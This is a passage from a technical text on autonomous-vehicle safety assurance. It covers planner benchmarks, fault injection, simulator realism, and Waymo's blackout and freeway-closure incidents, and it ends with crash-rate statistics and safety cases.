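Open-loop tests have improved since 2023. The NAVSIM benchmark still shows the planner a recorded scene only once, but then simulates its four-second plan. It scores the plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, instead of on closeness to the human driver's path.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners tested both open-loop and on the closed-loop Bench2Drive. They found that distance from the human's path did not usefully predict closed-loop driving. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the figures in their table give −0.14. The NAVSIM score predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

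That result has two limits. First, NAVSIM uses real images and Bench2Drive uses images from a game engine, so developers presumably trained a separate network for each. The correlation may therefore reflect the quality of a design, whereas a safety argument concerns one trained network. Second, a high closed-loop score on Bench2Drive doesn't necessarily mean that a planner is safe, because the score also penalizes slow driving. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score on NAVSIM, came fifth of the eight on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

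Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to NAVSIM. Before the test, software renders camera images from many positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. The planner plans once from the original scene and again from each rendered position *x*ᵢ. The second-stage scores then enter an average with weights proportional to

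*w*ᵢ = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x̂*‖² / 2σ²),

where *x̂* is the point that the first plan reached, so starts close to that point count most. A planner that drifts has to show that it can recover. Across 83 planners, this score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. The gain is worth having, but it is measured against another simulator.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran released networks unchanged in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real scenes. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route. Lao Siji is also the name of their own system, which adapts the driver-assistance model openpilot.

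| System | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim score | AlpaSim scenes scoring zero, of 433 | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 | 0.460 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 | 0.182 |

DrivoR had the best NAVSIM score but failed outright in half of the 433 AlpaSim scenes. However, the two systems that did well in AlpaSim had trained in it, and Gao and colleagues also used those scenes to choose their final design. Neither system had trained in HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, where WA-JEPA, second on NAVSIM, was level with Lao Siji. The AlpaSim scores therefore partly reflect prior exposure to AlpaSim, though DrivoR was weak in both simulators.

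The closed-loop runs also revealed an interaction that scores on recorded driving could not have shown. When Gao and colleagues sent the network's plan straight to AlpaSim's steering controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. The controller acts to reach the planned positions on time, and if the plan requires more braking than the car can deliver, it steers hard instead. A contract between the network and the controller would have needed a limit on planned deceleration.

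Component scores are still useful. In the experiment described earlier, Schreier and colleagues found that a detector's ordinary accuracy predicted collisions well. Open-loop tests are an easy way to discard bad candidates, but a good score is weak evidence that a particular car will stay on the road.

### Putting errors in on purpose

A closed-loop test in which everything works provides little evidence of how the system behaves when something goes wrong. In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately introduce an error and observe what the rest of the system does.

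Researchers can introduce faults at several levels. In *FaultGene* (2026), real computing hardware drives a simulated car while the researchers delay sensor data, shift a sensor's assumed position and flip individual bits in the processors. Nascimento and colleagues, whose intersection experiments came up earlier, altered the list of objects that perception passes to control. Their results don't depend on which camera or network produced the error, so they still apply after a team replaces the camera if the new one makes the same kinds of error.

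More severe faults are not always more dangerous. In Nascimento and colleagues' simulations, a blind strip multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.4 when it was 40 degrees wide, by 6.1 at 50 degrees and by 5.3 at 60 degrees. The last two figures are not statistically distinguishable, but a team that tested only the widest strip could not assume it had covered the worst case.

The number of possible faults, moments and places is enormous, so some tools test only a selection. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used a statistical model of the car to pick faults likely to leave it with less room than it needs to stop, and reported a 3,690-fold speed-up. Because the faults are selected this way, the share that cause a crash does not measure how often crashes will happen on the road. In the earlier formula for the probability of harm, fault injection helps to estimate P(harm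 | *e*), but the frequency of each error *e* has to be estimated from other evidence.

### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all these results come from simulators. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It gives false confidence if the car passes in simulation and fails on the road, and a false alarm if the reverse happens. A single agreement rate counts both errors the same way. Suppose a car would fail 10 of 1,000 scenarios on the road. A simulator in which it passes all 1,000 agrees with the road 99% of the time but finds none of the failures.

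Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this gap. About three-quarters tried to reduce it, for example with more realistic images, but only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A more realistic image may not change how the car behaves, and a small timing error can reverse the result of a braking test. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios in both settings and reporting both kinds of disagreement.

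*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports an uneven match between a simulator and a real vehicle. The peak slide angles were close, at 87.6 degrees for the real vehicle and about 85 in simulation. But the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real roll. Speed may explain much of the difference in acceleration. The real runs peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated ones at 12.8 m/s. On a curve of a given radius, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so this difference would give a factor of (12.8/5.6)² ≈ 5.2. Speed cannot explain the difference in roll, because the real vehicle was slower but rolled more. An engineer who used this simulator to check for rollovers could get false confidence from it, even though it predicts the peak slide angle well.

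An imperfect simulator can still reduce the amount of real testing needed. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to choose which cases to run with a real car on a track. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs real and simulated runs of the same events and uses the simulated results to correct for chance variation in the real sample. If the two sets of results have correlation ρ, and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. With ρ² = 0.57, a value from one of the paper's experiments, the estimate would be as precise as one from 2.3 times as many real runs. The correlation has to be estimated from events that occurred in both settings, so the method helps least with rare crashes.

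### When one component changes

All this evidence applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Suppose the detector in the braking example reads distances 10% short, so an obstacle 50 metres away appears to be 45 metres away. Engineers tune the planner on the complete car and find that the car stops in time if it reacts at a reported 45 metres. They then replace the detector with one that reports distances exactly. The new detector does better than the old one on every detector test, but the car now reacts when the obstacle is actually 45 metres away. The car needs 49.3 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

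A component trained or tuned on another component's output adapts to the errors in that output as well as to the correct answers. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in 2015 with the phrase "changing anything changes everything". Waymo's school bus recall may have had a similar cause.

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that improving one model sometimes made the system worse, even after they retrained the models that used its output. Their experiments included a system that detects cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. This could happen if a depth network became more accurate on the road surface, which fills most of the image, but slightly less accurate on pedestrians. Its average score would rise, but the detector would lose information that it needs and that retraining cannot restore.

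Testing changes one at a time can also miss their joint effect. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting fake medical images that revises itself in rounds. In one round it adopted seven changes, each safe on its own. Together they shifted the balance of its errors, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds did not correct the imbalance.

Developers guard against such effects with regression testing, rerunning a stored set of tests after every change. If a car passes 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from its normal operation, the team can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such scenarios. After an update, the team can re-establish that bound by rerunning the scenarios in a closed-loop simulation, if it trusts the simulator. Replaying recorded sensor data isn't enough, because the new version may steer somewhere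 the recording doesn't cover. The bound also stops being valid if the team keeps adjusting the software until those same scenarios pass. Evidence from miles the old version drove on public roads is harder to replace than simulation results.

Stored tests cover only the situations that someone thought to store. For example, a test for the defect behind Waymo's recall would not cover a wrong answer from a remote worker.

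Contracts can limit how much an update invalidates. If the planner's engineers had relied only on a guarantee that reported distances are within 10% of the true distance, they would have made the car react at a reported 54.3 metres, and it would have been safe with either detector. However, it would often have braked earlier than it needed to. A learned planner is harder to protect this way because it may depend on any regularity in the detector's output, including ones the contract doesn't cover.

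## Where the system ends

Engineers usually test self-driving cars one at a time, in a simulator or on a track. On the road, each car runs the same software as thousands of others and waits for answers from the same remote staff. It also depends on traffic signals, phone networks and road crews that its operator does not control. STPA has no rule for how much of this belongs in the control structure, so an analyst has to find one elsewhere.

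### A test for what to include

One workable test is to include any person, organisation or service that can lead to a hazard by sending a command, supplying information or withholding a response. For a driverless car, a police officer directing traffic sends commands. A highway department that closes a lane supplies information through cones, signs and perhaps a schedule published days earlier. A remote agent who doesn't answer the car's question withholds a response, as does a hotline operator who leaves a fire crew on hold while one of the company's cars blocks their engine. The hotline operator doesn't communicate with the car, so an analyst who listed only the car's inputs and outputs would leave the hotline out.

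The test also applies to the shop's assistant. Suppose the assistant sends a refund request to an outside payment service, which issues the refund but sends no confirmation. If the software repeats the request, the shop pays the refund twice. The payment service therefore belongs in the analysis, although the shop neither built nor runs it.

One objection to this test is that it has no natural stopping point. A power company supplies electricity to traffic signals, so it can withhold information from every car that relies on them. A state regulator oversees the power company, and a legislature sets the regulator's powers. An analyst who followed every link would include the government of California in the analysis of a robotaxi.

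The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen accepted part of this. He observed that accident investigators have no objective rule for when to stop looking for causes, and tend to stop when they reach a familiar one that they know how to fix. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he arranged the people who control a hazard in layers, from government and regulators through company managers to the staff and the work itself. Decisions should pass down, and information about their effects should pass back up. People in each layer respond to their own pressures, such as cost, and often can't see how their decisions combine with everyone else's.

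Leveson built on these layers in *Engineering a Safer World*, where each layer imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback on whether they work. She suggests drawing the system's boundary around the conditions its designers can control. Roel Dobbe applies the same thinking to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Dobbe argues that technical choices about a model cannot make a system safe by themselves, so the analysis has to cover the setting in which people use the system, the people it affects, and the formal and informal institutions around it.

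Under Leveson's criterion, the power company is outside a robotaxi operator's analysis because the operator can't keep the power on. But the operator can decide what its cars do in a blackout, so the analyst should list a blackout as a condition the system has to handle, just as a contract states its assumptions about the environment.

This answers most of the objection, though the boundary now depends on who is doing the analysis. A team of software engineers who cannot hire anyone might reasonably treat the number of remote agents as fixed. Their managers can change that number, so for the managers it belongs inside the system. The layers help because they show who should take over a question that the engineers have to leave open. A company can still draw its own boundary too narrowly, which is one reason to have a regulator.

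### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But the software sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer.

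Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars then stood still at intersections and added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The company saw no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours, but at about 5 p.m. the volume of requests began to far exceed the usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its ride service. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the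 rest. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. (The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently by mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.)

The city's emergency services described the same evening in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, although the city had messaged driverless-car companies to avoid the area. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes,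 most of it on hold.

Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city also recorded a Waymo car in the way of the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. That car may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal.

### One queue for the whole fleet

To answer requests as fast as they arrive, a company needs at least

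staff = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes 30 seconds. The requests then occupy

1,000 × 0.5 × 30/3,600 ≈ 4 people.

In a blackout, suppose that each car asks 20 times an hour. Now they occupy

1,000 × 20 × 30/3,600 ≈ 167 people.

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). If 70 people served the 1,000 cars in the example, they could answer 140 requests a minute, so each car would get an answer about once every 7.1 minutes. It would drive for only 2.5 of those minutes before its next request and stand still for the other 4.6. At any moment, about 650 of the 1,000 cars would be stationary.

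Doubling the fleet to 2,000 cars would not put any more of them in motion. The staff could still answer only 140 requests a minute, and each answer lets a car drive for 2.5 minutes, so they could keep only 350 cars moving. This supports the city's request that regulators make emergency plans scale with fleet size, since a plan that worked for 829 cars could fail badly for twice as many.

A test of one car would not reveal the hazard, which arises when hundreds of cars need the same few people at the same time. In the test, the car reaches a dark traffic signal, sends a request, gets an answer within 30 seconds and drives on, which looks like sensible caution. An analyst working through STPA's table could list "no answer comes and the car stays" and rate it a nuisance, because one stationary car seldom does much harm. Multiplying one car's small chance of an unanswered request by the number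 of cars would also give the wrong result, since that chance depends on how many other cars are sending requests.

The power cut put pressure on other shared resources too. Waymo had begun sending cars back to its depots at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. The city's 911 operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars, and spent part of that time waiting for Waymo. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which cars may need to reach the remote staff.

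It isn't clear how much that last problem contributed. Soon after the event, a Waymo spokesperson blamed some of the delays on the outage's effect on "local connectivity", according to an article carried by LightSource. When the company explained the delays to the commission in January, it mentioned only the volume of requests. The difference matters because more staff would not help a car that cannot reach them. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent that evening or how many agents were working, and at a city hearing in March its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

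In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor management of the request queue may also have contributed. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so if agents answered requests in the order they arrived, they might have cleared a car to proceed while the one in front of it was still waiting. Smith says this kind of jam may be hard to undo if the developer treats each car as independent. He is speculating from what he has seen elsewhere in the industry.

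### Reducing the load

Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive, and in the example, 163 of the 167 would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Designing the software to send fewer requests would be much cheaper, since two an hour would occupy only about 17 people.

Waymo has mostly taken this route. It told the commission that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context at dark signals, so they make fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. At the March hearing, the company said it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems and more training for hotline staff.

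The region marking is a new command that reaches many cars at once, so it needs its own hazard analysis. Staff could mark a region too late, or leave the marking in place after the power returns. If the marking made cars too likely to treat a working signal as dark, every car in the region could make that mistake at the same time.

Another remedy is to change what a car does while it waits. Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for the stable, stopped state that a driving system should reach when it can't continue a trip. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for that state, because a car that pauses in an active lane has not made the situation safe, as a human driver would. If waiting cars pulled over to the kerb, a long queue would still delay passengers but would block fewer ambulances. Pulling over isn't always possible from the middle of a jam, so this would work best for cars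 that had not yet reached the intersection.

### Closed freeway lanes

In a second series of events, someone had the relevant information before the cars arrived. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first of these events. In April 2026, on two days in Phoenix, six Waymo cars drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

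Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had Waymo's fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a person on board. The company began installing new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating its driverless cars by 29 June.

Closed-lane incidents then resumed. Waymo's later recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three appear to involve the cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. That week another Waymo car seemed to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's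 freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Waymo then also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the company stressed that the Route 101 incident involved no crashes or injuries. To resume in California, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

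On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a permanent remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for that problem on 6 November. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. That number includes the sixth-generation cars, so comparing it with the 3,871 in June does not show how fast the fleet grew.

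### What is known about the causes

Waymo told NHTSA that, in the May incursions, its software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception error, while the second resembles the school bus recall, in which one reasonable goal overrode a more important one. Waymo has not said which explanation applied to which car, or what the other hazards were. The space for a description of the cause is blank in both NHTSA's original June version of the filing and the amended version of 2 July.

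The June remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. In effect, the company expanded the system's boundary to include whoever schedules roadworks and whoever passes the schedule on to the cars.

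Nobody outside Waymo can yet tell why incursions continued. The original defect may have survived the update, a later release may have brought it back, or the autumn closures may have had layouts the new software didn't cover. It is also unclear whether the Burlingame closure was in any schedule available to Waymo. Without the number of closures the cars handled correctly, the eleven autumn incidents don't show whether the June update reduced the rate of incursions.

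The June remedy also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that has entered a construction zone. That makes sense for one car, but if overnight roadworks across a region sent many cars into closures at once, their requests would all go to the same staff who had a backlog in December. Someone analyzing only the freeway problem would have no reason to count those requests.

### The same mistake in every car

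Shared software makes incidents cluster. Suppose ten human drivers approach a badly marked closure and each has a 1% chance of driving into it, independently of the others. The chance that three or more do so is about 1 in 9,000. Now suppose the ten cars run identical software, and 1% of closures have a layout that misleads it every time. All ten cars then enter 1 closure in 100. The average number of incursions per closure is 0.1 in both cases, so the two groups would look equally safe if we counted only incursions per mile. Road workers would face very different risks, because one car entering a closure gives them some warning, while a stream of cars may leave them nowhere to go.

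Real cars fall between these extremes. Two Waymo cars see the same cones from different positions and in different traffic, so one may go in while the next stays out. Human drivers are not independent either, because they tend to follow the car in front.

Shared software also makes correction faster. Waymo could take its whole fleet off the freeways by changing what the cars may do, and install the June update on its driverless cars in about two weeks. No authority could retrain several thousand human drivers that quickly. But an inadequate correction also reaches every car.

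An analyst who treated the fleet as the system could add a requirement that makes no sense for a single car. As soon as one car entered a closed lane, the company's software would direct the others away from that stretch of road until someone had checked it. This would not have helped the first car at Burlingame, and it would have helped the other two only if they were far enough behind. If the first car failed to recognise the closure, a remote agent, a road worker or the police would have to report the entry, so the company would also need staff free to take the call.

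## Judging the whole vehicle by road miles and safety cases

A driverless fleet's record on public roads reflects much that component tests and simulators leave out, such as slow answers from remote staff and badly marked roadworks. A long enough record could therefore show directly how safe the whole system is, though it would have to be very long to establish the rate of deaths.

### Miles without a death

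In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate as high as *F* with 95% confidence, the record must be one that a car with that rate would achieve only 5% of the time:

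(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / *F*.

With *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Each death raises the number of miles required. By the same reasoning (the author's calculation), a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also found that a car whose true fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is better. A much safer car needs far fewer miles. If its fatality rate is a fifth of the human rate, it has an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths.

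Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. Its fleet later grew so quickly that it had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula treats every mile as a draw from the same distribution, so it applies to one version of the car in one mix of places, but both change over time. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace 275 million miles would take about 16 months. In the year to November 2026, it changed the software three times for recalls alone. Adding up miles from different releases is valid only if each release is at least as safe as the last, which is part of what the miles were meant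 to show. Waymo replies that splitting the record by release would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that researchers have long pooled different versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's record so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the next release.

New cities cause the same difficulty. None of Waymo's large markets gets much snow, so its record says almost nothing about driving on ice.

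The human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock point out that a car that is safer than today's drivers may not keep that advantage over drivers in the next decade.

Another objection is that the formula considers only the miles. A contributor to a safety-engineering mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would put such a car on the road without good prior reasons to trust it, and that the miles should add to that confidence. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure before launch that the car's fatality rate is a tenth of the human rate, and thinks it is otherwise double the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the engineer should be about 99% sure of the lower rate. An engineer who starts out only 50% sure should be 89% sure after the same miles.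 The result therefore depends heavily on whether the confidence before launch was justified, and safety cases, discussed below, are one way to justify it.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It counts every crash in which its car was in traffic and made contact, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police-reported crashes, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report.

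| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The percentage reductions come from Waymo. The author calculated the crash counts from these and Waymo's totals of crashes avoided, and the intervals by treating the human crash rate as exactly known. The true uncertainty is larger, above all in the first row, where Waymo leaves out any crash for which it could not get a police report.

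The safety benefit varies by type of crash. At the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They would have been in 169 front-to-rear injury crashes and were in 88. Other drivers probably caused many of those 88, since a car that follows the rules can still be hit from behind.

Waymo does not analyse deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers on surface streets in four of Waymo's areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is higher than 1.09 partly because a collision between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. By the author's calculation, zero or one fatal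 crash over that distance would be significantly better than human driving at 95% confidence, but two or three would not.

A crash may count even if the driverless car did little to cause it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period in the table. A car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane.

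Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that happen now, but simulations of past crashes cannot reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

### Criticisms and replies

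An obvious criticism is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. It has answered much of this criticism by publishing its data, and a journal has published the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. An independent study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, is more convincing. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

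The judgements were subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), no other company publishes enough data for such a comparison, and US rules do not require them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage data and so covers every company that files crash reports. But it cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than people do.

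The choice of streets for the benchmark also matters a good deal. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the second figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is presumably because Waymo uses the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Waymo's choice seems the better match, but the city's 90% reduction depends heavily on it. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 47% lower than 1.27, so the existence of a reduction is much more certain than its size.

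Small samples explain some other differences. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate in Austin 4% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's later figures for the city, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

Critics also object that the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A New York report argued that robotaxis should have to match professional drivers. According to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, the report's researchers first claimed that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire cars, then retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. The current version, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, describes Waymo's record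 as encouraging but still calls for the comparison with for-hire drivers. Waymo responds that there are no public figures for professional drivers' crashes and mileage across the outcomes it studies.

There is better evidence that the age of the car explains little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of people driving recent models with modern driver assistance.

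The mix of roads is a more serious limitation of the result. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

Finally, many robotaxis travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by a similar amount. That answers most of the objection, but if empty trips add traffic, the city as a whole will lose some of the benefit per mile.

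### Why a good average can hide a repeated hazard

Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a deployment "safe". One reason is arithmetic. The overall rate is an average over situations,

overall rate = Σ (share of miles in situation *s*) × (rate in situation *s*),

so a situation that takes up a tiny share of the miles barely affects it, however badly the car handles it.

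A crash table would look the same with or without the school bus defect discussed earlier, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a car meets a loading bus once every 5,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 50, which makes four violations per million miles. If one violation in 10,000 injures a child, the fleet's injury rate rises by 0.0004 per million miles, which is too small to notice in a total of 0.67. Over 271 million miles, the cars would wrongly pass about 1,085 loading buses, with roughly a 10% chance that any child was hurt.

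The freeway incursions are even less visible, because the comparison leaves out freeways and would not count an incursion without a collision anyway.

On these figures, the fleet still prevents far more injuries than the defect causes, which is a good reason not to take every car off the road. The company should still fix the defect, because it can do so and keep the benefit. American recall law likewise requires a manufacturer to remedy a safety defect even if its cars have an excellent overall record.

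### What a safety case contains

Crash statistics are also available only after people have used the system. To decide whether to release it, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

The author starts with a claim that someone could show to be false. "The car is safe" is too vague, while "the car can carry passengers without a driver on these streets, at up to 45 mph, without unreasonable risk" at least specifies the setting. The author then divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why they would together establish it. Each of the smallest claims needs evidence, such as a track test or an inspection record. The author must also list the assumptions, because the conclusion fails if one of them is false. After release, the operator keeps checking the claims and assumptions against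 what happens on the road, and withdraws or repairs the case when they no longer hold.

Here is a sketch of one branch for a car approaching a marked crossing (the author's illustration). The claim is that the car stops for anyone who steps onto the crossing while the car is at least 25 metres away and travelling at no more than 12 m/s. Four smaller claims support it:

- Perception reports the person within 0.3 seconds. The evidence is a set of recorded encounters, by day and at night, with people of different heights and with wheelchairs and prams.
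- The planner orders full braking within another 0.5 seconds. The evidence is closed-loop simulation, including runs with late and flickering detections.
- The brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² or more. The evidence is track tests with worn tyres and a full load.
- The complete car stops in time. The evidence is track runs with moving dummies, using the software version intended for release.

Component evidence enters in the first three lines. The calculation that joins them is

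12 × 0.8 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 21.6 metres,

which leaves a margin of 3.4 metres. Like the earlier braking contract, it assumes a dry road. To cover rain, the developer could add a rule that the car approaches wet crossings at 11 m/s or less, which keeps the stopping distance to 23.9 metres even if braking falls to 4 m/s². The case then needs evidence that the car can tell when the road is wet.

Even if the detector finds all of 3,000 recorded pedestrians in time, the formula used earlier for deaths only shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that meets 20,000 people on crossings each day would miss 20 of them. The safety case therefore has to include evidence of what happens after a miss, for example that lidar still detects the person, and that a dark coat at night does not make both sensors miss them.

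Once the service is running, the operator could count how often a car enters an occupied crossing or brakes later than the calculation allows. If the rate exceeded a limit chosen in advance, the operator would reopen this branch of the safety case, even if nobody had been hit.

### Two standards and one company's method

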